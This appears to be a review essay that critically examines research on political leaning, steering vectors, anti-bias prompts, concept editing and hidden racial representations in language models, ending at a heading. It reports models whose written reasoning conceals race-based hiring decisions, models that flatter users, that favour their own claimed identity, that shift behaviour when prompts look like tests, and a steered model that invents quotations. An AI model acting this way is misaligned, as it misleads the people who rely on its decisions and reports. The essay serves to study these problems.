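Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* examines whether a model infers a person's politics and adjusts its answers. Asked to name the party of a tweet's author, the tuned model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.945 on all the tweets and 0.935 on held-out ones. Tam takes the gap as evidence that the model represents more about party than it states. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because accuracy depends on where a model draws the line between the parties, while AUROC measures only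 ranking. Still, a gap this large suggests that asking the model is a poor way to find out what its activations contain.

A direction from the difference in means had an AUROC of only 0.715, and Tam infers that partisanship occupies several dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap between directions for truth, but the direction that detected truth less well was better for steering. Tam steered with the probe's weights, so the difference in means might have worked better.

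She tested 150 prompts, adding vectors 15 to 30% as long as the activations. Steering also changed some answers to questions that weren't explicitly political. When asked about the best places in the United States to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other inexpensive cities when steered to the right. Its advice on home energy did not change. The steered model also invented quotations and attributed them to real people who fitted the chosen side, including a member of Congress and a former president.

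But the direction doesn't always control the stance. The model opposed repealing Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, whichever way it was steered. When steered to the right on adding judges to the Supreme Court, the model called the idea "a power grab by Trump" but then defended its legality. These results would make sense if the direction partly represents which politicians and sources belong with each party, as well as which policies they support.

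Removing the direction didn't make the text reliably neutral. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument, but its text on repealing Obamacare leaned left. Tam suggests that the model may lean left overall, that it may take more than one direction to represent partisanship, or that later layers may restore the signal. It's also possible that removing the direction, which sets the score to zero, doesn't make this kind of text neutral because its neutral point is not zero, given the offset of 0.169.

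These experiments show that the model can infer a politician's party from their tweet and that changing the activations can change its answers, but none of them includes a conversation with a user. They therefore don't establish Tam's conclusion that models return text that matches a user's inferred politics. To establish that, researchers would have to vary what users reveal about themselves and measure both the partisan score and the answer to the same question. Such an effect is plausible, because a conversation changed both Gemma's internal scores and its answers in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

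### Forced choices and open answers

Many studies report that language models lean left, which seems at odds with the balanced text a model produced in *The Neutral Mask*. Tam proposes that the format of the tests explains the difference. Questionnaires such as the Political Compass require a model to agree or disagree with statements, so it can't answer that there are arguments on both sides. Its answers may count as progressive on those questions without showing a general political leaning. Tam's prompts allowed qualified answers, and the model gave them.

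*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and also found that wording, language, answer format and the way of eliciting answers could all change a model's measured position on a political questionnaire. Language had one of the largest effects, especially on the economic axis, which depends on only 18 questions.

The forced-choice format alone doesn't explain why forced answers lean left. If a model had no leaning and the questions were well balanced, its forced answers should favour the right about as often as the left. Tam would have to show that the questionnaires are unbalanced or otherwise favour progressive answers. She did not give Llama 3.1 a forced-choice test, so her study can't show that the same model leans left in one format but not in the other.

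Open answers also provide evidence of a lean. Without steering, all three models in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote texts that GPT-4o rated as left of centre on average. But the prompt began each reply with "Regarding [issue], I believe that", which discourages a balanced answer and so weakens this evidence. IssueBench, a 2026 test based on realistic requests for help with writing, is a better counterexample. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it found persistent biases across models that depended on the issue.

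Even an answer that presents both sides can favour one. In an example from Kim and colleagues, Mistral wrote an essay on abortion that gave each side's arguments, then ended with the statement that "the right to choose is a fundamental human right". Counting the perspectives in an answer would not detect this. The order of the arguments, their length and the choice of words can also favour a side.

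A model can tend to pick progressive options when forced to choose, as when a user asks for a one-word answer, and still give balanced explanations when asked for an overview. Users encounter both behaviours. Calling the forced choices an artefact assumes that open answers are the true measure of a model's leaning, which Tam's experiment doesn't establish.

### Features labelled as neutral or biased

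Researchers have also looked for neutrality itself inside a model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reports experiments with 29 sparse autoencoder features in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) lists the features' labels, which include "Objectivity, impartiality, unbiasedness", "Political neutrality, non-partisanship" and "Gender bias awareness". An automated method generated each label from texts on which the feature was active.

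Anthropic first checked how far it could change the features without damaging the model. Scores on tests of general and medical knowledge stayed fairly stable at steering factors between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers then measured social bias and political leaning within that range. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that tests for stereotypes, to measure social bias, and questions about abortion and immigration to measure political leaning.

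| Feature | Outcome measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Overall social bias | Down about 3% |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Age bias | Down 17% |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | Up 13% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | Up from 32% to 50% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | Up 24 points |
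| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50 points |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6 points |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | Up 3.9 points |

The first two rows compare factors of 0 and 5, and the others compare −5 and 5. Some results matched the features' labels. For example, the abortion feature changed answers about abortion, but it also changed answers about immigration far more than the feature about immigrants did. Increasing awareness of gender bias made the model more biased by this measure, perhaps because it brought gender into answers where gender was irrelevant.

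A feature's label describes the kind of text that activates it. Discussions of impartial judges, claims of objectivity and accusations of bias might all activate a feature labelled "unbiasedness", even if the model never used that feature to make its own answers fair. Anthropic likewise notes that the contexts in which a feature is active don't necessarily predict the effect of steering it. So the label alone doesn't show that the model has a concept of being unbiased that guides its behaviour.

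The neutrality features provide somewhat better evidence, because increasing either "Neutrality and impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance" tended to reduce bias scores in all nine social categories. This consistency suggests that the features represent something broader than a topic. However, accuracy also fell slightly when "Neutrality and impartiality" was increased. Many BBQ questions don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. A feature that only made the model less willing to choose would lower the bias score, but it would also cause wrong answers where the text does settle the question. Increasing "Multiple perspectives and balance" didn't reduce accuracy, so caution alone is a less likely explanation for its effect.

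Anthropic treats 50% anti-abortion answers as neutral on the issue, but it is hard to tell from that score how the model reached its answers. A model that chose at random between two options would also score 50%, as would one that took a firm liberal position on half the questions and a firm conservative position on the other half.

Prompts were no more precise. In tests reported by Durmus, telling the model to oppose abortion in general produced 83% anti-abortion answers, while telling it to oppose abortion strongly produced 68%. A prompt expressing mixed feelings about abortion produced 47% anti-abortion answers, but a prompt describing a balanced view of immigration produced 24% anti-immigration answers. Prompts about one issue also affected answers on the other. When the prompt expressed general support for abortion rights, 16% of answers were anti-immigration, compared with 41% when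 it expressed strong support.

Feature steering had side effects in another model too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used it to change when Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuses requests. The model also refused safe requests more often, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. The names given to features can also be disputed, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) suggests.

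In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues instead used labelled examples to compute a separate steering vector for each of eight kinds of social bias. They report that vectors tuned on the BBQ benchmark improved results on it by an average of 12.8% and outperformed prompting in every case. The improvements on two other bias tests were 8.3% and 1%, so part of the gain seems specific to BBQ's definition of an unbiased answer.

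## Anti-bias instructions in hiring and other decisions

People also use language models to make decisions about others, such as whether to interview a job applicant or approve a loan. Bias is easier to test in these decisions than in politics, because researchers can give a model two versions of a case that differ only in the person's race or gender and see whether the answer changes. They can then add an instruction to be unbiased and repeat the test.

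### Matched cases and early success

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, ran such a test on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model. A language model wrote 70 short cases that ended in a yes-or-no question, such as whether a firm should offer an applicant a job. The researchers intended "yes" to be the favourable answer in every case. Combining nine ages, three genders and five races gave 70 × 9 × 3 × 5 = 9,450 prompts. For each one they computed

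response = log (P(yes) / P(no))

This is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. An increase of 1 logit raises a probability of 50% to 73%. The researchers preferred logits to plain probabilities because when a case almost always gets a "yes", the probabilities for different groups can differ only slightly.

Without anti-bias instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and people of other races over white people. It was less favourable to people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt suggested these traits through a name instead of stating them.

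The researchers then tried a range of instructions. As a control, they asked for an unbiased answer that didn't rely on stereotypes, but they don't describe this instruction as one of the most effective. Two longer instructions did better. In one, they warned the model that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences. In the other, they told the model that the profile mentioned protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and asked it to decide as if it had seen a redacted version. With either instruction, the average difference between groups fell to about 0.15 logits, and the responses still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

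Tamkin and colleagues took this correlation as a sign that the instructions had not distorted the decisions much. But a correlation can't detect a shift that affects all responses equally. If an instruction changed three responses from −1, 0 and 2 to 2, 3 and 5, the correlation would be 1, even though the first answer would have changed from "no" to "yes". The original responses are also an odd standard, since they contain the bias that the instruction should remove. A better standard would have been the model's response to an actually redacted profile.

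Christian and Mazor (2026) reused the cases in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* and found that they also had faults. A language model had filled in the demographic details and often changed other words as well. Of the sets of versions that should have differed only in race, 91% contained other differences. In a case about joining the army, 60-year-old recruits were described as "young", "older" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. In two cases, "yes" was the unfavourable answer. Some of the measured discrimination may therefore come from the model that wrote the prompts. These faults don't explain why the anti-bias instructions reduced the discrimination, because the cases were the same with and without the instructions.

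### Real résumés and company details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether anti-bias instructions still work when a prompt looks more like real hiring. Karvonen and Marks took more than 100 real information technology résumés and gave each one different names and pronouns, so the same résumé appeared under "Tamika Williams (She/her)" in one version and "Todd Baker (He/him)" in another. The model had to say whether to interview the candidate. In these tests, a model is "unbiased" if it recommends interviews at the same rate for both groups.

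Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The first was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second was a slightly adapted version of the legal warning from Tamkin and colleagues. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements. The fourth was a three-paragraph statement of principles that warned against favouring any group, even with good intentions.

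In a simple version of the test, the average gap across the four instructions was 2 percentage points or less in all four open models, consistent with the earlier findings. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the average gap rose to almost 12 points in Mistral Small 24B. The table shows how many percentage points more often five of the models chose to interview Black candidates than white candidates.

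| Instruction | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma-3 12B | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief legal reminder | 14.4 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Detailed legal warning | 4.1 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Check for hidden assumptions | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Statement of principles | 13.0 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 |

No instruction worked best in every model. The brief reminder left almost no gap in GPT-4o but the largest one in Claude 4 Sonnet, so a developer who tests a wording on one model cannot rely on it in another. Gender gaps were generally smaller, and the clear ones favoured women.

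Models also favoured Black and female candidates when given details from General Motors or from Palantir, a data analysis company. The diversity language on Meta's page might have encouraged models to favour these candidates, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted it. Tamkin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Claude 2.0. They suggested that training against racism and sexism might have overcorrected, or that the people who rated answers during training had unusual preferences, but neither team tested these explanations.

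Part of the increase comes from lower acceptance rates. In the simple test, the open models accepted about 85 to 95% of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap between the two groups' acceptance rates. An advantage of 0.4 logits raises an acceptance rate of 95% by only 1.6 points, but a rate of 50% by 9.9 points. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% with Meta's details, so the same preference would have produced a larger gap. But Mistral's gap also grew when measured in logits, from about 0.17 to 0.49. Gemma-2 27B's grew only from 0.10 to 0.13, so most of that model's increase may come from its lower acceptance rate.

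The results show that success in a simple test doesn't carry over to a more realistic one. The instructions may still have had some effect. Every realistic prompt included one, so the experiment can't show whether the gaps would have been larger without them.

Models may also respond to signs that a prompt is a test of bias. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models short prompts about people's appearance and varied the wording. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked like a test question, the models shifted towards "they" and away from "he". Choosing a pronoun is very different from making a hiring decision, but this is another reason to distrust good results on prompts that resemble a benchmark. This effect can't fully explain the hiring results, because the realistic prompts also contained instructions that mentioned race and gender.

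### Written reasoning that doesn't mention race

Karvonen and Marks also asked the commercial models, which had so far answered only "yes" or "no", to give one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer. In a third version, they added a strict selection rule, saying that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and that most solid professionals would not qualify. The table gives the gap in favour of Black candidates, averaged over the four instructions, with Meta's details in every prompt.

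| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, strict selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Claude | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

The Claude row includes results from two models. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the strict rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the last two columns. In Gemini, reasoning removed the gap and the strict rule brought it back. The rule hardly changed GPT-4o's gap in percentage points, but the relative gap grew. The model now accepted only 18% of white candidates and 22% of Black candidates, which made a Black candidate about a quarter more likely to get an interview.

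A company may not be able to catch such bias by reading a model's reasoning. The researchers searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely, using a somewhat looser selection rule and the longer reasoning it had learned to produce in training. It favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision depended on which version it read, and it never acknowledged this in its reasoning.

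In one of these cases, the résumé described about 20 years of technical work in the military. The model judged Tamika Williams's core skills transferable and recommended an interview, but it cited Todd Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company as a reason to reject him. Either argument would look reasonable on its own. A single pair can't prove that race or gender caused the difference, since a model's answer can also change for incidental reasons. However, such reasons would not favour the same groups across all the résumés.

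Karvonen and Marks also looked for signs of this inside the models, using an exploratory analysis of which sparse autoencoder features most influenced the choice between "yes" and "no". Features related to race and gender seemed more prominent in models that later showed larger gaps. When a model reasoned before answering, these features were easier to find by working back from its later layers than from its final output, so the model may process demographic information that it doesn't write down. The researchers treat these results as only suggestive because they examined few models, could have run the analysis in many ways, and could not consistently predict which instructions would fail.

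### Affine concept editing step by step

If an instruction can't stop a model from using race, researchers can try to edit its activations so that the candidates' races are indistinguishable. Karvonen and Marks did this with affine concept editing. They found the direction for race using Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic cases, which specify each person's race and gender, and then used it to edit the model's activations on the real résumés.

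At each layer, they took the difference in means between the two groups, using the activations at all token positions, and divided each number in it by how much that number normally varies. This keeps a few highly variable numbers from dominating the direction. Finally, they scaled the result to length 1:

u = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviations, scaled to length 1

The target is the midpoint between the two groups' scores along this direction:

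b = (score of average A + score of average B) / 2

While the model runs, the edit moves every activation h to that midpoint:

new activation = h − (h·u − b) × u

Suppose each activation has two numbers, group A's average is (7, 4), group B's is (1, 0), and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4), and dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 4). This has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). Group A's average scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.4 and group B's scores 0.6, so the midpoint b is 4.

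For example, the same résumé might be submitted in two versions, one with a name from group A and one with a name from group B. The group A version has activation (6, 3), which scores 6. That is 2 above the midpoint of 4, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (4.8, 1.4). The group B version has activation (2, 1), which scores 2, so the edit adds the same amount and gives (3.2, 2.6). Both versions now score 4, so a later layer that reads only this direction reads the same value for both. The two activations still differ, however, and if the model also represents race along another direction, the edit leaves that part in place.

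Setting the score to zero would also make the versions equal along this direction, but it would move the activations further from their usual values. In early trials, this simpler edit worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but it made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers. The researchers therefore used the midpoint. They applied the race and gender edits together, at every layer and token position.

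### What the edit changed

The next table shows the average race gap in the open models before and after the edit, when the prompt included Meta's details. Positive numbers mean bias towards Black candidates and negative numbers mean bias towards white candidates. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Average gap before | Average gap after | Range over the four instructions after | Change in MMLU score |
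|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | −3.2 to 1.8 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.3 | −2.7 to 1.8 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 to 0.9 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | −1.4 to 0.0 | −0.48 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps are typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. This is true of the averages across instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out, but some gaps under single instructions were larger. For example, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points when prompted to check for hidden assumptions. Even so, the edit reduced the race gap far more reliably than any of the instructions had. Each instruction was tested on about 220 pairs, so a gap of 0.5 points amounts to a single decision.

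The edit also worked when race was less obvious. The researchers replaced the names with membership of a college alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. After the edit, the gap was about 1 point in Mistral and 2 points in Gemma-3 12B, both now in favour of the mostly white colleges. The models were probably inferring race from the college names, since a direction learned from other texts removed most of the effect, though the names can also signal prestige and region.

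The direction came from labelled groups, but it passed a causal test. Changing the activations along it changed the decisions as predicted, on a kind of text that wasn't used to find it. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan (2025) edited representations of race in two smaller models but reduced bias by only about half, and the edit worked poorly with other prompt templates.

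The edit seems to have done more than remove a preference. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards, it accepted 67% of both. Mistral's acceptance rates went from 34% for white candidates and 46% for Black candidates to about 33% for both. The researchers say that such changes primarily reflect the correction of the bias. If the edit had only corrected the bias, we would expect the new rate to fall between the two original ones, but Gemma-3 12B's is well above both.

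The choice of midpoint may be responsible. It comes from short synthetic cases, and real résumés may have a different midpoint along the same direction, just as a score of zero on Tam's partisan axis may not be neutral for every kind of text. In the numerical example, both versions of a résumé move to 4 even if the natural midpoint for résumés is 9. This closes the gap between them but gives both activations values that are unusual for résumés, which may change the model's decisions about everyone.

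The method requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it only to the four open models and not to Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o. They covered only two races and two genders. Other characteristics, such as age or disability, would need their own labelled groups and directions.

### Group gap and distance from the blinded decision

Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both reached equal treatment, one by accepting more people and the other by accepting fewer. The gap between groups can't show which change was right, because it only measures the difference between groups. Christian and Mazor therefore used the model's decision when the prompt omits race and gender as a baseline, and measured how far its other decisions were from it.

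They corrected the cases of Tamkin and colleagues, kept 65 of them, and wrote each as a fixed template so that the versions differed only in demographic words and the grammar that goes with them. Two genders and four races gave 65 × 2 × 4 = 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they" for the person. The researchers ran these on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, and computed

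distance from the blinded decision = average of |response with race and gender − response without them|

with responses in logits, as before. They tried three direct instructions. In a fourth condition, the conversation continued with a copy of the case without race and gender, presented as if the model had rewritten it, and the user asked the model to consider only that copy.

| Condition | Distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance, GPT-4.1 | Differences between groups |
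|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 | Present in both models |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 | Reduced, but both models still favour Black people |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 | Both models still favour Black people, and Qwen favours women |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 | Both models still favour Black people, and Qwen favours women |
| Case rewritten without them | 3.81 | 7.25 | None detected |

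By the usual measure, the instructions helped somewhat, and the rewritten case solved the problem. But all four conditions moved the models' responses further from the ones they gave when they weren't told race and gender. The worst result came from asking a model what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, which is the most direct way to ask for the blinded decision.

This is possible because the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a woman and a man with identical finances apply for a loan. When the prompt omits gender, the model's response for each applicant is −0.5 logits, a 38% chance of "yes".

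| | Response for the woman | Response for the man | Group gap | Distance from the blinded decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.1 (52%) | −0.7 (33%) | 0.8 | (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 |
| With an anti-bias instruction | 2.0 (88%) | 2.0 (88%) | 0 | (2.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.5 |

The instruction has removed the gap, because both applicants now get the same response. It has also made the model approve two loans that it would probably have refused if it hadn't known the applicants' gender. An audit that compared only women with men would find no gap and would miss this change.

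Something like this happened in Qwen, whose responses became more favourable overall under all three direct instructions. GPT-4.1's responses also became more favourable overall under the instruction to ignore race and gender. An instruction can also reverse a bias. In a case about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when told to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged across cases, so a model may show no overall gap between groups even though gender still affects many of its decisions.

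The distances don't measure how many decisions changed. A response that moves from 4 to 8 logits adds 4 to the distance, even though "yes" was almost certain at both values. Some of the movement may also come from the instruction itself rather than from race or gender, because the baseline seems to be the blinded case with the ordinary question, so the two prompts differ in both the instruction and the demographic details. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also adding "do not discriminate" to the blinded cases. Still, an unexplained shift is a problem for anyone who wants to use the decision, whatever its source.

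The blinded decision is also an imperfect standard of fairness. A profile without race and gender can still contain clues to them, such as the name of a college. Christian and Mazor also acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact about someone, such as why a job applicant's career was interrupted.

### Asking a blinded copy

People can't forget what they know, and they find it hard to estimate what they would have thought without it. A language model has the same difficulty within one conversation because its attention layers can still access the earlier tokens. But a program can restart the model with a different prompt. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the answer.

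This works because the copy never receives the person's race or gender and so has nothing to ignore. Those details can affect the result only at the last step, when the original model decides whether to adopt the copy's answer. The researchers calculated the combined probability as

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after seeing yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after seeing no)

Suppose the blinded copy answers "yes" 40% of the time, and the original model answers "yes" in 95% of cases where the copy answered "yes" and in 10% of cases where it answered "no". The original model's overall "yes" rate is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.44, close to the copy's 0.40. The two rates would be equal if the original model always adopted the copy's answer.

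Both models adopted the copy's answer in most cases. Their responses under all three direct instructions were then closer to the blinded ones than they had been with no instruction, and the differences between groups were no longer significant.

For this result, however, the researchers supplied correctly redacted prompts. When the models had to use the tool on their own, they did so in at most about a third of cases, and almost never when told not to discriminate. Their redactions were also incomplete. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts it sent to the copy, and Qwen left them in 78%. An organisation that can redact a case reliably could send only the redacted version and use that answer. The tool would be more useful where nobody knows in advance which details a model should ignore.

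### Other biases and other instructions

Hiring decisions can also depend on a preference unrelated to the candidate's race or gender. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. The models also rated security software and a medical chatbot built on one of the two. A system prompt told each model which AI it was, sometimes falsely. The ratings tended to favour the option that matched the identity in the prompt, even when that identity was false. A randomly drawn rating for the matching option is higher than one for the other option 65.6% of the time.

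The researchers repeated half of these comparisons with a system prompt that also told the model to be "neutral and unbiased". The overall rate was 64.9%, so the instruction changed very little. In a test where the models matched names with good and bad words, the same instruction did not change Gemini's preference for its own name and only slightly weakened GPT-4o's. However, GPT-4o refused to answer more often with the instruction.

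Lehr and colleagues conclude that the preference is more than role-play, because a model only playing a role should have switched to an unbiased one. This doesn't follow, since a model could play a character that favors its own developer and still describes itself as neutral. They did not examine activations, which might have shown whether the instruction changed anything inside the model.

Some instructions do help. Christian and Mazor also gave their two models 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about the dishes. Every prompt included both sides' accounts, and only which side was the user's varied. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by 9.34 logits on average, and most of the instructions they tried reduced this to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.94 logits. Qwen's preference for the user started at 16.10 logits and stayed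 above 11 under every instruction.

Both models came much closer to a blinded decision when they were given the answer of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, but some favouritism remained. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer in 83% of cases where that answer favoured the user and in 76% where it didn't. The researchers call this "knowing sycophancy". A simpler explanation, which doesn't require any intention by the model, is that the user's identity was still in the prompt and affected the last step.

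These results are compatible with *AxBench*, where prompts beat every steering method at bringing a concept into a model's answers, because an anti-bias instruction has to keep a concept out. The candidate's race is still in the prompt, and the instruction mentions it again. The instruction also doesn't specify the unbiased answer, so the model has to estimate how much its other preferences have affected the decision and correct by exactly that amount. GPT-4.1 overcorrected when it turned against the user.

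## Equal decisions with different internal states

Some models make the same decisions for different groups without any anti-bias instruction. One explanation is that the model doesn't represent the difference between the groups, so it can't affect the decisions. Another is that the model represents the difference, but later layers don't use it or block its effect, which researchers call suppression. An audit that only compares decisions can't distinguish these explanations. Tam's work on political leaning raised a similar problem, because the tuned model's partisan scores were compressed but not eliminated.

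### Matched mortgage applications

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for a hidden difference of this kind in mortgage decisions. They work at the Bank of England but present the views as their own. Their paper is a preliminary draft, so the final version may differ. They ask readers not to quote it without permission, so what follows is a paraphrase.

The researchers created 1,500 pairs of applications. Each application gave a name, credit score, income, loan amount, county, and the loan's size relative to the property's value. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 typically Black names or 15 typically white ones. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, which has 48 layers. They blocked every answer except "A" for approve and "B" for deny, and measured the margin, which is the score of "A" minus the score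 of "B" before conversion into probabilities. A positive margin means approval.

Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, 12 in favor of the white applicant and 10 in favor of the Black applicant. The margins were also similar. Approvals rose with the credit score, so the model was responding to relevant information. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also treated the two groups alike.

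These results don't show that Gemma is fair in general. The mortgage prompts are short and plain, and the same model showed little racial bias on similarly simple hiring prompts until Karvonen and Marks added details about the company.

### A difference that grows through the layers

Tripathy and Buckmann then recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers. At every layer, they subtracted the mean activation for white names from the mean for Black names to get the difference in means, μ.

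In Gemma, the length of μ rose from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. It also grew through the layers of Llama and Qwen. The researchers conclude that the models amplify information about race while keeping it from affecting decisions, and that Gemma's last layer acts as an extra safeguard by removing most of the difference.

Some of this pattern may only reflect the overall size of the activations, which tends to grow because each layer adds to the residual stream. In Gemma, the difference was about 1% of the activation's size both at layer 24, where the difference begins to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. Between those layers, it therefore grew roughly in proportion to the activation. The final drop could come from normalisation, because the software library the researchers used usually returns the last activation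 already normalised.

Even so, the difference is still present when the model answers. To check that it wasn't just the effect of changing a name, the researchers ran a placebo test with pairs of white names and pairs of Black names. The resulting vectors were much shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the activations. The model therefore probably represents something that separates the two lists of names. Race is the obvious candidate, but the lists could also differ in how common the names are or which social class they suggest, and the placebo test wouldn't reveal that.

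### Steering the decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the difference can affect decisions by adding multiples of μ to the activations, with strengths of up to 40. They used 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 white and 31 Black applicants.

| Applicants | Original decision | Steered towards | Effect in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Approve | Black names | Almost all became denials in layers 18 to 24 at strength 40 |
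| Black | Approve | White names | Much weaker |
| White | Deny | Black names | Few became approvals |
| Black | Deny | White names | Few became approvals |

Tripathy and Buckmann call this effect asymmetric, reasoning that the first two rows would show similar results if the model treated the groups symmetrically. But the rows could differ even if the vector had equal and opposite effects. Suppose that moving towards Black names always lowered the margin and moving towards white names always raised it by the same amount. Approved white applicants would then lose their approval, while approved Black applicants would keep theirs.

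The last row is a better test of asymmetry, because steering towards white names there should have turned some denials into approvals. It may have failed because the denied applications were too far from the boundary. If steering moves the margin by 3 in either direction, an approval with a margin of 2 becomes a denial, but a denial with a margin of −5 stays a denial. Gemma denied almost three quarters of the applications, so many were probably far below the boundary. The average change in margin would show whether the effect itself was asymmetric.

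In Qwen, the asymmetry was reversed. Steering had the most effect on applications with Black names, and it worked in later layers than in Gemma. If both models had learned the same stereotype about race and credit from similar text, the effects would probably have gone in the same direction. The researchers conclude that models differ in how they suppress the information. In Llama, steering produced no reliable reversals. In the layers where it had an effect, "A" and "B" together had less than half the probability, so the model would often have written something other than an answer.

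### Moving a late difference to an earlier layer

Steering had little effect in Gemma's late layers, where μ is longest. The late difference could be noise that builds up during the computation, or it could still contain information relevant to the decision that the remaining layers no longer use. Tripathy and Buckmann designed a cross-layer test to find out. They took μ from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46, added it at layer 24, where steering does work, and computed

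effectiveness = share of approvals reversed by the later layer's μ / share reversed by layer 24's own μ

The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of 10. Effectiveness was above 1 for vectors from layers 44 and 46, so the researchers conclude that the difference in the late layers is an amplified signal about race rather than noise.

The test would be more convincing if the vectors had been scaled to the same length, but the draft describes no such adjustment. For example, if μ had a length of 100 at layer 24 and 1,200 at layer 46, layer 24's own vector would add 4,000 at a strength of 40, while the one from layer 46 would add 12,000 at a strength of only 10. If μ were 1% of the activation's length at layer 24, the activation would be about 10,000 long, so the vector from layer 46 would be longer than the activation it was added to. The placebo test has the same problem.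 Vectors from pairs within one racial group reversed far fewer approvals, but they were shorter, so they changed the activations less at the same strength.

The researchers also looked for the difference among sparse autoencoder features. They examined layers 12, 24, 31 and 41 using a public set for Gemma with about 16,000 features per layer. For each feature, they estimated how much its activity depended on the applicant's race after accounting for the financial details and county. The features that depended on it most had no recognisable connection with race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that the set was too small to include the right ones. It's also possible that μ mostly represents something other than race.

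### Whether oversized vectors create new behaviour

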